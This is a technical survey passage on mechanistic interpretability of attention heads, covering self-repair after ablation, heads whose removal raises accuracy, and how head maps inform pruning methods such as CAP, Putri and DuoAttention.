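Removing a head sometimes does no harm because later parts of the model compensate for it. Sometimes removal even helps, because the head was pushing the model away from the right answer. A low ablation score can therefore mean either that a head does little, or that it is important but later parts of the model can compensate for its removal.

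### Backup heads in GPT-2

The first well-known case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which sorted 26 heads in GPT-2 small into seven classes. The study gave the model sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The model gets about 80 percent of these right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). Some heads detect the repeated name, others keep later heads from attending to it, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

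When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, other heads that don't normally copy the name began to do so. They called these heads backup name movers. They also found negative name movers, which lower the correct name's score. They speculated that these heads help the model hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

The team suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

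### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a seven-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They gave the model 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and switched off one whole attention layer at a time by replacing its output with the output from a different prompt, a method called resample ablation.

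A layer's direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is turned off and all later layers react. For most of the layers and prompts tested, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose some of their input.

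Two reactions explain the difference. In the team's examples, a later attention layer (layer 20) added much more to the answer after they switched off an earlier one. Late MLPs, which normally push the top answer's logit down, also pushed it down less when the layer promoting that answer was off. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two reactions together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

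### How much of a single head's effect comes back?

A whole layer is a large thing to remove. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several model families and used ordinary text instead of one kind of question. They measured self-repair on the logit of the correct next token:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

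Here $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, meaning that the rest of the model compensated when one was removed. This compensation was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's lost contribution, so the model predicted better without the head. For L20H14, a head in the small open research model Pythia-410M, the direct effect had no clear relation to the damage from ablating the head.

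Rushing and Nanda think ablation can still identify the most important heads, even when it understates their effect, because a few heads matter much more than the rest. Only borderline heads risk being mislabeled. That is less reassuring for pruning, because the borderline heads are the ones someone has to decide whether to remove.

### What does the repairing?

Some self-repair happens when no later head or MLP is left to react. Before the model computes its logits, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. A head's output often points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more:

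$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$, so the 2 percent change in length offsets more than half of the loss of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate this effect at very roughly 30 percent, but their paper describes that figure in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair. The effect probably does more to preserve logits than to keep the model's answer correct, because the final rescaling multiplies the logits of all tokens by practically the same factor and so can't change which token comes first. If removing a head lets a wrong token overtake the right one, the wrong token stays ahead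 after rescaling.

The result depends on the type of ablation. For one head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, $S$ shrank in 91 percent of cases with resample ablation, 99 percent with mean ablation and 100 percent with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been helping. Rushing and Nanda therefore advise against using zero ablation to find out what a head does. It is still the right test for pruning, because it has the same effect as deleting the head.

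Removing a head can also stop later components from cancelling part of its output, a mechanism called anti-erasure that involves no substitute. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A small number of neurons often account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases tested. These neurons vary from prompt to prompt, so one can't correct for them using a fixed list.

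Real substitutes such as the backup name movers need another explanation. Rushing and Nanda speculate that the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and that many layers reduce whatever error is left in it. A later head would then copy a name only if no earlier head had done so. As evidence, the backup name movers do copy names in other text, and they began to copy when given the stream that the name movers normally receive. Induction heads, however, don't seem to trigger self-repair when removed, although the evidence is anecdotal. If this is right, ablation scores are more trustworthy for induction heads than for late heads that write the answer.

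### Removing several "harmless" heads

If removing one head does no harm, that doesn't show the head is useless, and the errors can add up when removing many heads at once. In a made-up example, head P normally gives the right answer its lead over the next-best token, but head Q supplies most of that lead if P is removed.

| Heads off | P adds | Q adds | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
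| P | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Q | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| P and Q | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The losses from deleting each head alone add up to 0.5, but deleting both together causes a loss six times as large. Michel and colleagues saw a steep drop when they removed many heads together, which fits this pattern. But that drop could also come from many small losses adding up, so it isn't direct proof of backups.

Causal head gating partly avoids the problem. The fit that pushes gates towards removal closes all the irrelevant heads at once, so the model has to do the task without any of them. Nam and colleagues checked this by switching off heads in order of irrelevance score, and the probability of the correct text hardly changed.

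### Roles that depend on the other heads

The guarantee holds only for one fit. Nam and colleagues fitted the gates ten times from different random starts on four Llama 3 models and three kinds of task. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B as percentages of all heads. A head counts as helping or interfering if its score is at least 0.5.

| Task | Helps in all fits | Helps in at least one | Interferes in all fits | Interferes in at least one |
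|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4 | 68.5 | 0.0 | 59.2 |
| Common sense | 18.7 | 60.3 | 0.6 | 22.2 |
| Mathematics | 25.3 | 75.0 | 1.0 | 21.2 |

For syntax, the share of heads that help in at least one fit and the share that interfere in at least one fit add up to 127.7 percent, so at least 27.7 percent of the heads help in one fit and interfere in another. Nam and colleagues conclude that the model contains several sets of heads that overlap little and can each do the task alone. They also conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active.

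Combining maps from different fits is risky because a head that is irrelevant in one fit may belong to the set that another relies on. Deleting every head that is irrelevant in either fit could destroy both sets. The heads that help in all ten fits, about 260 of the 1,024 for mathematics, are a safer guide to what to keep.

Related skills can also share heads. Nam and colleagues used the contrastive version of the method to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget how to infer a task from examples while still following written instructions, and then to do the reverse. They fitted the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the sixth task was forming plurals, removing the ability to follow instructions lowered accuracy on instruction prompts from 98 percent to zero, and on example prompts only from 98 to 92. Removing the ability to learn from examples lowered accuracy on example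 prompts to zero, but also lowered it on instruction prompts from 98 to 21. On some of the other tasks, the model kept the other skill whichever one was removed.

Heads that interfere in every fit are rare, with about ten in Llama-3.1-8B for mathematics. More heads interfere in a single fit, and switching them off kept raising the probability of the correct text until none were left.

### Single heads whose removal raises a score

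In *SEAL* (2025), Lee, Seok and colleagues looked for such heads in LongChat-7B, an open model that reads up to 32,000 tokens. The model had to find the number on a named line of a very long list. Removing a single head raised or lowered accuracy by about 20 percent or more, and a head that hurt accuracy at medium lengths tended to hurt it at long ones too.

The team then reduced the harmful heads to 90 percent of their strength. At 31,000 tokens, this raised accuracy from 32 to 56 percent. Weakening the helpful heads lowered accuracy. Weakening the harmful heads and strengthening the helpful ones, each by a tenth, worked better than weakening the harmful heads alone. The published scores all come in steps of two points, which suggests 50 questions at each length, so the 24-point gain would be 12 more correct answers.

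Even a harmful head can produce some useful output. Removing L1H18 helped more than removing any other head, but most of the benefit came from removing one of the 128 numbers in its output, and removing some of the others lowered accuracy. A map with one score per head can't show these differences. The full SEAL method can therefore learn a strength for each number in a head's output, instead of one for the whole head. It learns these strengths from 50 synthetic examples and leaves the model's other weights unchanged. This raised LongChat-7B's accuracy at 31,000 tokens to 80 percent with one strength per head and to 88 percent with one per number.

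The results for mathematics are easier to doubt. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, removed single heads from four layers of four models and tested each version on MATH500's 500 problems. Removing L15H0 from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct raised accuracy in counting and probability by 16 percent, while removing L0H3 reduced some models' accuracy to nearly zero.

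Scores in that subject move in steps of about 2.6 points, which implies 38 problems, so the gain is at most six problems. It is also the best result from many heads tested on the same problems, and some head will always do well by luck. When the team removed the 12 heads in layer 21 of this model one at a time, 11 of the removals raised the geometry score, 9 lowered the precalculus score and 8 lowered the algebra score. It's more likely that the intact model happened to miss a few geometry problems it could nearly solve than that 11 heads in one layer all interfere with geometry.

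The team's method, SPRINT, has better support. It learns from 1,500 training problems to predict which head to remove for each new question. On separate test problems, where a question counted as solved if any attempt was right, SPRINT beat ordinary repeated sampling for nearly every number of attempts, with the largest gains for one to four. But SPRINT chooses a head separately for each question, which permanent pruning can't do.

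### At most three heads, tested on new questions

In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?* (October 2026), Nguyen, Bair and Kolter tested the effect of removing each head of a model on one set of questions. They took the ten heads whose removal helped most and tested all 165 pairs and triples of them. They settled on the best choice before measuring its effect on new questions. The table shows accuracy on the new questions, in percent, before and after removing at most three heads.

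| Model | Arithmetic | BoolQ | HellaSwag | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 70.4 → 83.5 | 82.6 → 84.9 | 75.8 → 77.1 | 50.4 → 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89.5 → 90.9 | 80.2 → 82.4 | 75.0 → 76.7 | 60.4 → 62.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.0 → 74.3 | 78.7 → 81.3 | 71.6 → 73.8 | 47.8 → 53.0 |

All twelve scores went up, by 1.3 to 13.1 points. Some of the gains are small for the size of the test. SmolLM3's gain on MBPP could be chance, since it solved only eight more of the 500 problems. The arithmetic gain, 131 more correct sums out of 1,000, is too large to be chance. HellaSwag's gains are also small, but they are probably real because the test has about 10,000 questions.

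SmolLM3 may have gained so much because the removed heads interfere with answering directly more than with adding. The model can write out its reasoning before it answers, but Nguyen, Bair and Kolter tested it with that mode off. Checking which wrong answers became right would help to settle this.

### Two tasks that disagree about one feature

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter constructed a small model in which training succeeds but leaves heads that make the model worse. Let $U$, $V$ and $W$ be random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. In task A, the inputs are $U$ and $V$, and the right answer is $bV$. In task B, the inputs are $U$ and $W$, and the right answer is $aU + cW$. So $U$ should have weight $0$ in task A and weight $a$ in task B.

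The attention model in the paper works out to a weighted sum, $w_0U + w_1V + w_2W$, with the same weights for both tasks. On task A its error is $w_0U + (w_1 - b)V$. Squares of signs are 1, and the product $UV$ averages to zero, so the mean squared errors are

$$R_A = w_0^2 + (w_1 - b)^2, \qquad R_B = (w_0 - a)^2 + (w_2 - c)^2$$

Training on both tasks equally sets $w_1 = b$ and $w_2 = c$, which works for both tasks. It also sets $w_0$ to minimise $w_0^2 + (w_0 - a)^2$. The derivative, $2w_0 + 2(w_0 - a)$, is zero at $w_0 = a/2$. This compromise gives each task an error of $a^2/4$.

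Now suppose one head carries the whole weight on $U$ and nothing else. Removing it sets $w_0$ to zero:

| | Error on A | Error on B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | $a^2/4$ | $a^2/4$ | $a^2/2$ |
| Without the head for $U$ | $0$ | $a^2$ | $a^2$ |

With $a = 2$, task A's error falls from 1 to 0 and task B's rises from 1 to 4.

The three heads in the model could instead share the weight on $U$, in which case removing any one of them would not have this effect. But Nguyen, Bair and Kolter prove that gradient descent from very small random weights puts nearly all the weight on each feature into one head. Roughly, this is because a head's weight on a feature is a product of several small numbers, so the head with a slightly larger weight learns the feature faster. Once it has learned the feature, no error remains to make the other heads' weights grow. Each feature lands in one of the three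 heads at random, so the chance that neither $V$ nor $W$ lands in the same head as $U$ is $\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{4}{9}$. If $V$ lands in the same head as $U$, removing that head leaves task A with an error of $b^2$, which is an improvement only when $b$ is smaller than $a/2$.

This shows a possible mechanism, but the paper doesn't claim that it causes the gains in real models. The toy model is given its features rather than learning them, and it can't weight $U$ differently for each task. A language model can usually distinguish a sum from a reading question, so it could learn to use a feature for one and ignore it for the other. The mechanism applies only where the model has failed to learn this. Earlier work cited by Nguyen, Bair and Kolter describes a plausible case, in which a multilingual model improved in one language when researchers removed heads that interfered with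 that language.

### What do the gains cost?

If conflict between tasks is the cause, removing the head must make another task worse, as in the toy model, where task B loses three times what task A gains. But an unhelpful head could also add noise, since it has to attend to something even when nothing is relevant. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which redundant heads add noise to the output in this way, and the model does better if it can turn such heads off for a given input. The paper doesn't study ablation gains in language models, but if noise were the cause there, removing the head might not harm other tasks.

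Testing the arithmetic version of SmolLM3 on BoolQ, HellaSwag and MBPP would help distinguish the two explanations. The main results of Nguyen, Bair and Kolter don't include such a test. Lee and colleagues ran one for SEAL, and LongChat-7B's MMLU score fell only slightly, from 42.5 percent to 42.3 with one strength per head and to 42.2 with the finer version. That is mildly encouraging, though MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and adjusting the strength of heads is gentler than deleting them.

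Removing a head could also do harm that accuracy doesn't measure, even on the task where accuracy improves. If the negative name movers in GPT-2 do help the model hedge, removing them might produce more right answers but also make the model more confident in its wrong ones. Perplexity on the same questions would reveal this, because it penalises a wrong answer more heavily the more confident the model was.

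## Does knowing what heads do make pruning better?

Knowing what heads do has improved pruning only modestly so far, and published comparisons rarely show how much of the improvement comes from knowing the heads' functions. Attention makes up only about a sixth of a typical model's weights, so a head map gives no direct guidance on most of what a pruning method removes. Head maps have been more useful for deciding which heads need a whole long text in memory and which need only a small part of it.

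### How much can one save by removing heads?

In Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers at each position, and each head works with vectors of 128 numbers. One head's query matrix therefore has 4,096 × 128 = 524,288 weights, and its block of the output matrix has the same number. Together they come to about 1.05 million. A key-value group consists of four such heads plus one key matrix and one value matrix, each of the same size again:

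$$4 \times (2 \times 524{,}288) + 2 \times 524{,}288 = 5{,}242{,}880$$

The MLP in each layer has three matrices of 4,096 × 14,336 weights. The whole model then divides up like this:

| Part | Number in the model | Weights in each | Total | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query heads with their output blocks | 1,024 | 1.05 million | 1.07 billion | 13.4% |
| Shared pairs of key and value matrices | 256 | 1.05 million | 0.27 billion | 3.3% |
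| All attention (256 key-value groups) | 256 | 5.24 million | 1.34 billion | 16.7% |
| MLPs | 32 | 176 million | 5.64 billion | 70.2% |
| Embedding and unembedding | 2 | 525 million | 1.05 billion | 13.1% |

Bair and colleagues halved this model's score on word problems by ablating five heads, but deleting that many would make the model less than 0.1 percent smaller. Deleting a quarter of all key-value groups would remove 4.2 percent of its weights. Removing heads alone can't achieve 20 percent sparsity, because the model would keep 83 percent of its weights even without any attention. Making it much smaller requires pruning the MLPs, which a head map doesn't cover.

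### What happens to shared keys and values?

Grouped-query attention reduces the savings further, because the four heads in a group share key and value matrices. Deleting one head leaves those matrices in place, along with the keys and values the model stores for every earlier token. Both can be removed only when all four heads are deleted.

Suppose someone removes a quarter of the heads at random, 256 of 1,024. The chance that a particular group loses all four of its heads is about $(1/4)^4$, or 1 in 256. With 256 groups, we'd expect about one to disappear, so the stored keys and values would shrink by less than half a percent. Removing 64 whole groups, which also contain 256 heads, would shrink them by a quarter.

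But whole groups are a coarse unit for pruning. L15H13, which copies an operand, may share its group with three heads that contribute little, and a map that labels single heads doesn't directly label the group. The cautious rule is to keep any group that contains an important head, which can mean keeping three expendable heads with it.

### How Causal Attribution Pruning works

Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by setting individual weights to zero instead of removing whole heads. Their unstructured pruning method, Causal Attribution Pruning (CAP), chooses those weights using scores from ablating each head, which serve as a map of one broad function, reasoning.

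The calibration data are 128 or 256 problems from each of three tests: GSM8K, ARC Challenge and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require combining several facts. CAP zero-ablates each head in turn and measures how much the prediction loss $\mathcal{L}$ goes up:

$$\Delta_h = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(M \setminus \{h\}) - \mathcal{L}(M)\big]$$

Loss is a finer measure than accuracy, since it can change even when no answer flips from right to wrong. Removing a head sometimes makes the loss jump on a few examples, so Sheth and colleagues split the data into three or five parts and take the median result. With the smaller data set, Llama-3-8B needs 1,024 × 384 passes, or about 393,000.

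Next, CAP rescales the scores to factors between 1 and 10:

$$I_h = 1 + 9 \times \frac{\Delta_h - \Delta_{\min}}{\Delta_{\max} - \Delta_{\min}}$$

The method multiplies each weight's absolute value by its head's factor and removes the weights with the lowest scores. For example, a weight of 0.02 in a head with factor 1 scores 0.02, while a weight of 0.005 in a head with factor 10 scores 0.05, so the larger weight is removed first. A binary search finds a single threshold for the whole model that leaves the target share of scores below it.

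MLPs have no heads, so CAP gives each MLP the average factor of the heads in its layer. MLPs hold four fifths of the weights in the attention and MLP layers, so most of CAP's decisions depend on these averages.

The paper also doesn't explain how to combine the factors of four heads that share a block of key and value weights. Its formula assigns each block to a single head, as if every head had its own.

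### The comparison with Wanda

Sheth and colleagues compare CAP with Wanda, a widely used method from 2024 whose inventors include Bair and Kolter. Wanda gives each weight the score

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ measures how large the $j$-th input of the matrix is over the calibration text. A small weight can matter if it multiplies a large input. For instance, a weight of 0.01 with an input size of 5 scores higher than a weight of 0.02 with an input size of 1. Wanda then compares each weight only with the others in the same row of its matrix, so every row loses the same share. It needs no ablation, and no knowledge of what any head does.

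The table shows accuracy in percent, and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Sparsity | Method | GSM8K | StrategyQA | ARC Challenge | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0% | none | 79.5 | 69.5 | 81.1 | 6.2 |
| | 10% | Wanda | 59.5 | 65.0 | 68.7 | 8.4 |
| | 10% | CAP | 71.5 | 65.5 | 74.2 | 8.4 |
| | 20% | Wanda | 72.1 | 60.5 | 43.9 | 8.7 |
| | 20% | CAP | 65.4 | 63.1 | 70.8 | 9.6 |
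| | 50% | Wanda | 1.7 | 51.7 | 8.5 | 55.6 |
| | 50% | CAP | 0.5 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 428.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0% | none | 42.9 | 64.3 | 55.2 | 6.2 |
| | 10% | Wanda | 46.4 | 65.1 | 34.0 | 5.8 |
| | 10% | CAP | 45.7 | 65.3 | 34.2 | 5.9 |
| | 20% | Wanda | 43.6 | 63.8 | 34.9 | 5.9 |
| | 20% | CAP | 44.4 | 64.8 | 33.4 | 5.9 |
| | 50% | Wanda | 11.5 | 49.5 | 44.7 | 9.8 |
| | 50% | CAP | 27.3 | 53.0 | 52.6 | 10.5 |

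At 10 and 20 percent sparsity, CAP is more accurate than Wanda in nine of twelve comparisons, but none of its leads on Mistral is larger than one point. The case for CAP at moderate sparsity therefore depends mostly on three results for Llama. CAP leads by 12 points on GSM8K and 5.5 on ARC Challenge at 10 percent, and by 26.9 on ARC Challenge at 20 percent. However, it trails by 6.7 points on GSM8K at 20 percent. At 50 percent, both methods ruin the Llama model's accuracy, and CAP leaves it lower than Wanda does on two of the three tests. CAP preserves more of the Mistral model's accuracy on all three.

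Some scores rise when more weights are removed, which shouldn't happen and makes even the large differences hard to trust. Under Wanda, Llama scores 59.5 percent on GSM8K with a tenth of its weights removed but 72.1 percent with a fifth removed. Mistral's ARC Challenge score drops by about 20 points at 10 percent sparsity and then recovers almost fully at 50 percent with CAP.

One possible cause is how the tests score answers. The prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning followed by a last line in a fixed format, such as "Answer: Yes", and only that line counts. Guessing on StrategyQA would score about 50 percent, so a score of 6.9 percent means that the model mostly failed to write a valid last line. Sheth and colleagues suggest that problems with answer format could explain CAP's loss on GSM8K at 20 percent. But Wanda's 43.9 percent on ARC Challenge could have the same cause. In that case,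 the headline result would show that CAP preserved the model's ability to end with a letter, which is useful but isn't the same as preserving scientific reasoning.

### How much of the gain comes from the head scores?

Unlike Wanda, CAP uses head factors, but it also ignores the size of the inputs and sets one threshold for the whole model instead of one for each row. Comparing the two therefore can't show whether the head factors improve pruning. A fairer test would set all head factors to 1 and leave the rest of CAP unchanged, which amounts to removing the smallest weights in the model. Another good test would be to shuffle the factors among the heads, the equivalent of a random-head control for this method. The paper reports neither test, though it lists simple pruning by weight size as a missing baseline.

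There is some evidence that the choice of calibration problems matters. When Sheth and colleagues scored the heads on Wikipedia text instead of reasoning problems, CAP tended to do worse on GSM8K and ARC Challenge, especially at 20 percent sparsity. They also found that removing whole heads by the same scores is "brittle", with performance declining sharply once a few important heads are removed by mistake. They give no figures for either finding, which is unfortunate because the second would be the most direct evidence on whether a head map can guide structured pruning.

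The rescaling can also leave a specialised head with almost no protection, even when the map identifies it correctly. The largest $\Delta_h$ in the model sets the top of the scale, and that score probably belongs to a universal head. If the most damaging head raises the loss by 5, a specialised head raises it by 0.1 and the minimum is zero, the specialised head gets a factor of 1.18, hardly more than a useless head gets.

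The borrowed MLP scores are probably the most serious problem, and Sheth and colleagues attribute the Llama model's collapse at 50 percent sparsity to them. Studies of arithmetic in language models suggest why. In Llama-3-8B, most heads in layers 15 to 27 have scores near zero, so the MLPs in those layers get low factors too. But Nikankin and colleagues traced the arithmetic calculation to the MLPs from layer 16 onwards, where few heads are needed because the operands are already in place. CAP may therefore prune most heavily where the arithmetic happens. That would fit its loss on GSM8K at 20 percent sparsity, although the CAP paper doesn't test this explanation.

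CAP also underperformed Wanda in early trials on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. The pruning is unstructured, so the pruned model runs no faster without special software or hardware.

### Removing key-value groups by perplexity

A much simpler approach is to remove groups of heads and check how well the model still predicts text. *Prune, Update and Trim* (Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme, 2026) does this in a structured pruning method called Putri. Putri first removes neurons from the MLPs and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. Then it measures the model's perplexity without each key-value group in turn. It deletes the groups whose absence does the least harm, each time removing as many groups as one layer contains, and repeats the test on the remaining groups.

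For Llama-3.1-8B at 50 percent sparsity, the formula for dividing the cuts between attention and MLPs removes 40 of the 256 groups of attention heads. Finding them takes five rounds and 1,200 perplexity measurements. Earlier work on removing whole attention layers found that a single sequence of text is enough for each measurement, so the search takes little compute. The 40 groups contain about 210 million weights, roughly one in twenty of the weights to be removed.

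The natural comparison is 2SSP, an earlier method that also prunes MLP neurons but removes whole attention layers. These are the perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Sparsity | Unpruned | 2SSP (whole attention layers) | Putri (key-value groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25% | 13.8 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50% | 13.8 | 63.8 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 8.6 | 23.5 | 18.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 6.4 | 34.8 | 39.3 |
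| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 6.4 | 278 | 163 |

Putri does better on the Qwen models but slightly worse on Llama at 50 percent sparsity. Much of its advantage comes from the MLPs. In the ablation study, leaving the MLP weights unadjusted clearly hurt results, particularly at high sparsity. Choosing whole attention layers instead of groups also made results worse overall, although some of the reduced versions occasionally matched or beat the complete method. So choosing groups seems to help, but not by much.

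All of these models perform poorly at 50 percent sparsity. Qwen3-14B's average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests falls from 72.3 to 45.1 percent, where guessing would give about 33 percent.

Perplexity on ordinary web text is also a risky guide for choosing which heads to prune. Most words in such text are predictable from the few words before them, so a head that retrieves a fact from 20,000 tokens earlier contributes little to the average and may look expendable. A functional map should help here. An obvious test, which the paper doesn't include, would be to run Putri's search with and without protecting the groups that contain retrieval or operand heads, then compare the two pruned models on tasks that need those heads.

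### Counting how heads overlap

Label-free methods can also take account of how heads work together. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, start from the error in a layer's output when a set $S$ of its heads is missing. In the notation used above, it is

$$\text{error}(S) = \sum_{a \in S} Q_{aa} + \sum_{\substack{a, b \in S \\ a \neq b}} Q_{ab}, \qquad Q_{ab} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \text{out}^a_i \cdot \text{out}^b_i\Big]$$

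$Q_{aa}$ is the squared length of head $a$'s output, and $Q_{ab}$ measures how much the outputs of heads $a$ and $b$ point in the same direction. Without the second sum, heads are ranked by the length of their output, which is close to the score that worked best for Sandoval-Segura and colleagues.

Suppose a layer has to lose two of the heads A, B and C, and removing each alone gives errors of 4, 5 and 6 respectively. Ranking the heads by these errors would lead us to remove A and B. But if $Q_{AB} = 3$, removing both gives an error of $4 + 5 + 2 \times 3 = 15$, because their outputs point the same way and the layer loses more in that direction. If $Q_{AC} = -2$, removing A and C gives an error of only $4 + 6 - 2 \times 2 = 6$, because their outputs partly cancelled each other. The method of Xu and colleagues picks heads one at a time and updates the errors after each choice, so it would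 remove A and then C.

In most layers of LLaMA2-7B, these interaction terms make up more than 60 percent of the summed absolute values of all terms, for both heads and MLP channels. Accounting for them raised the pruned model's average accuracy on seven tests from 40.9 to 44.9 percent at 50 percent sparsity. Choosing how much to cut from each layer mattered even more, since accuracy was only 34.0 percent when the same share was cut from every layer.

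The calculation covers only heads in the same layer, so it can't capture backup heads and other forms of self-repair in later layers. But it takes only about three minutes for LLaMA2-7B, and the pruned models run faster. At 20 percent sparsity, the time to generate 128 tokens fell from 2.69 to 2.24 seconds.

For models with grouped-query attention, Xu and colleagues prune individual query heads and delete a pair of key and value matrices only after pruning every head that uses it. At 10 percent sparsity, their method lowered Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on the seven tests from 70.3 to 67.5 percent. LoRAP, which compresses attention weights instead of deleting heads, scored 66.7 percent, and the older LLM-Pruner scored 63.5 percent.

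These figures aren't directly comparable with CAP's because the tests and the kind of sparsity differ. Sink-aware pruning and HARP complicate the comparison further because they rely on a sign of inactivity or on a head's layer, which takes almost no knowledge of what heads do. To show that a functional map helps, a study would need map-guided pruning to outperform methods like these on the same model, with the same number of weights removed.

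### Maps of MLP neurons

MLPs contain most of the weights, so some researchers map the functions of neurons instead of heads. One of these studies includes the kind of control that CAP lacks. In *Improving Generalization in LLM Structured Pruning via Function-Aware Neuron Grouping* (2026), Yu, An and colleagues sort each layer's MLP neurons by the kind of context in which they matter. The method, called FANG, works in four steps:

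1. It runs 128 passages of Wikipedia text through the model and sorts the tokens in each layer into seven clusters with similar internal vectors.
2. It uses gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to predictions in each cluster, and assigns an equal number of neurons to every cluster.
3. It puts neurons that matter for several clusters in an eighth, shared group and exempts them from pruning.
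4. It prunes each of the seven groups separately, giving more weight to tokens from the group's own cluster and from similar ones.

Yu and colleagues prune attention heads using existing techniques, without labeling the heads by function. One of these techniques, OBC, adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each removal.

They then added the parts of FANG to OBC one after another and measured LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on seven tests:

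| Version | 30% sparsity | 40% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| OBC alone | 57.9 | 52.5 |
| + different sparsity for each layer | 59.2 | 53.9 |
| + shared neurons exempt from pruning | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| + pruning by functional group | 59.8 | 55.0 |
| Complete method with random groups | 59.2 | 53.9 |

Pruning by functional group adds 0.2 points at 30 percent sparsity and 0.6 at 40 percent. It beats pruning by random group by 0.6 and 1.0 points at those sparsities, but the random version also picks its shared group at random, so this difference includes the benefit of protecting the right shared neurons. Most of the total improvement comes from pruning some layers less than others.

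The choice of calibration data can have a similar effect. When Yu and colleagues used instruction-following examples instead of Wikipedia text, OBC with different sparsity for each layer reached 60.4 percent at 30 percent sparsity, slightly more than FANG, but perplexity was worse, at 10.2 compared with 7.2. Sorting neurons by function may therefore partly make up for calibration text that doesn't resemble the tests. On Llama-3.1-8B at 20 percent sparsity, the complete method beat OBC by a larger margin, 64.5 to 56.9 percent, but there is no breakdown to show how much of that gain, if any, came from the functional groups.

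Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks*, use independent component analysis, which separates a mixture of signals into sources that are as independent as possible. Neuroscientists apply it to brain imaging data to find regions that are active together. Liu and colleagues apply it to MLP neurons, extract 128 "functional networks" per layer from each batch of 40 texts, and keep the neurons that stand out in any of them.

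Of the methods compared with functional-network pruning, the strongest is FLAP, which ranks neurons by how much their activity fluctuates. When both methods use the same correction term at 20 percent sparsity, functional-network pruning has a higher average score over six tests, by 1.0 point on Vicuna-7B and 0.1 on LLaMA2-7B. At 30 percent, FLAP scores about 1.4 points higher on both models. Although the networks are called "functional", the method only finds neurons that are active together and doesn't identify what they do.

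### Using a map to shorten the cache

When a model reads a long text, the keys and values it stores, called the KV cache, can take up far more memory than its weights. Llama-3-8B's weights take up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but the cache for a million tokens needs 137 gigabytes, according to Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*. They save memory by keeping the keys and values of all tokens only for heads that need distant information. The other heads, which they call streaming heads, keep only those of the first few tokens and the most recent ones.

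This is a good use for a head map because the label describes what the intervention changes, which is whether a head needs the middle of a long text. Labelling errors also do less harm than in pruning because every head keeps its weights. A wrongly labelled head still works normally on short texts, and an operator can change its label without repairing the model.

Xiao and colleagues don't use attention scores to make their map. They define a retrieval head as one that significantly changes the model's output when it can see only the first and the recent tokens. Each key-value head gets a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which mixes two versions of its output:

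$$\text{output} = \alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{streaming attention}$$

All gates start at 1. The training texts are long passages with ten random sequences of 32 words hidden in them, which the model has to repeat at the end. Training adjusts only the gates, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} + 0.05 \sum |\alpha|$$

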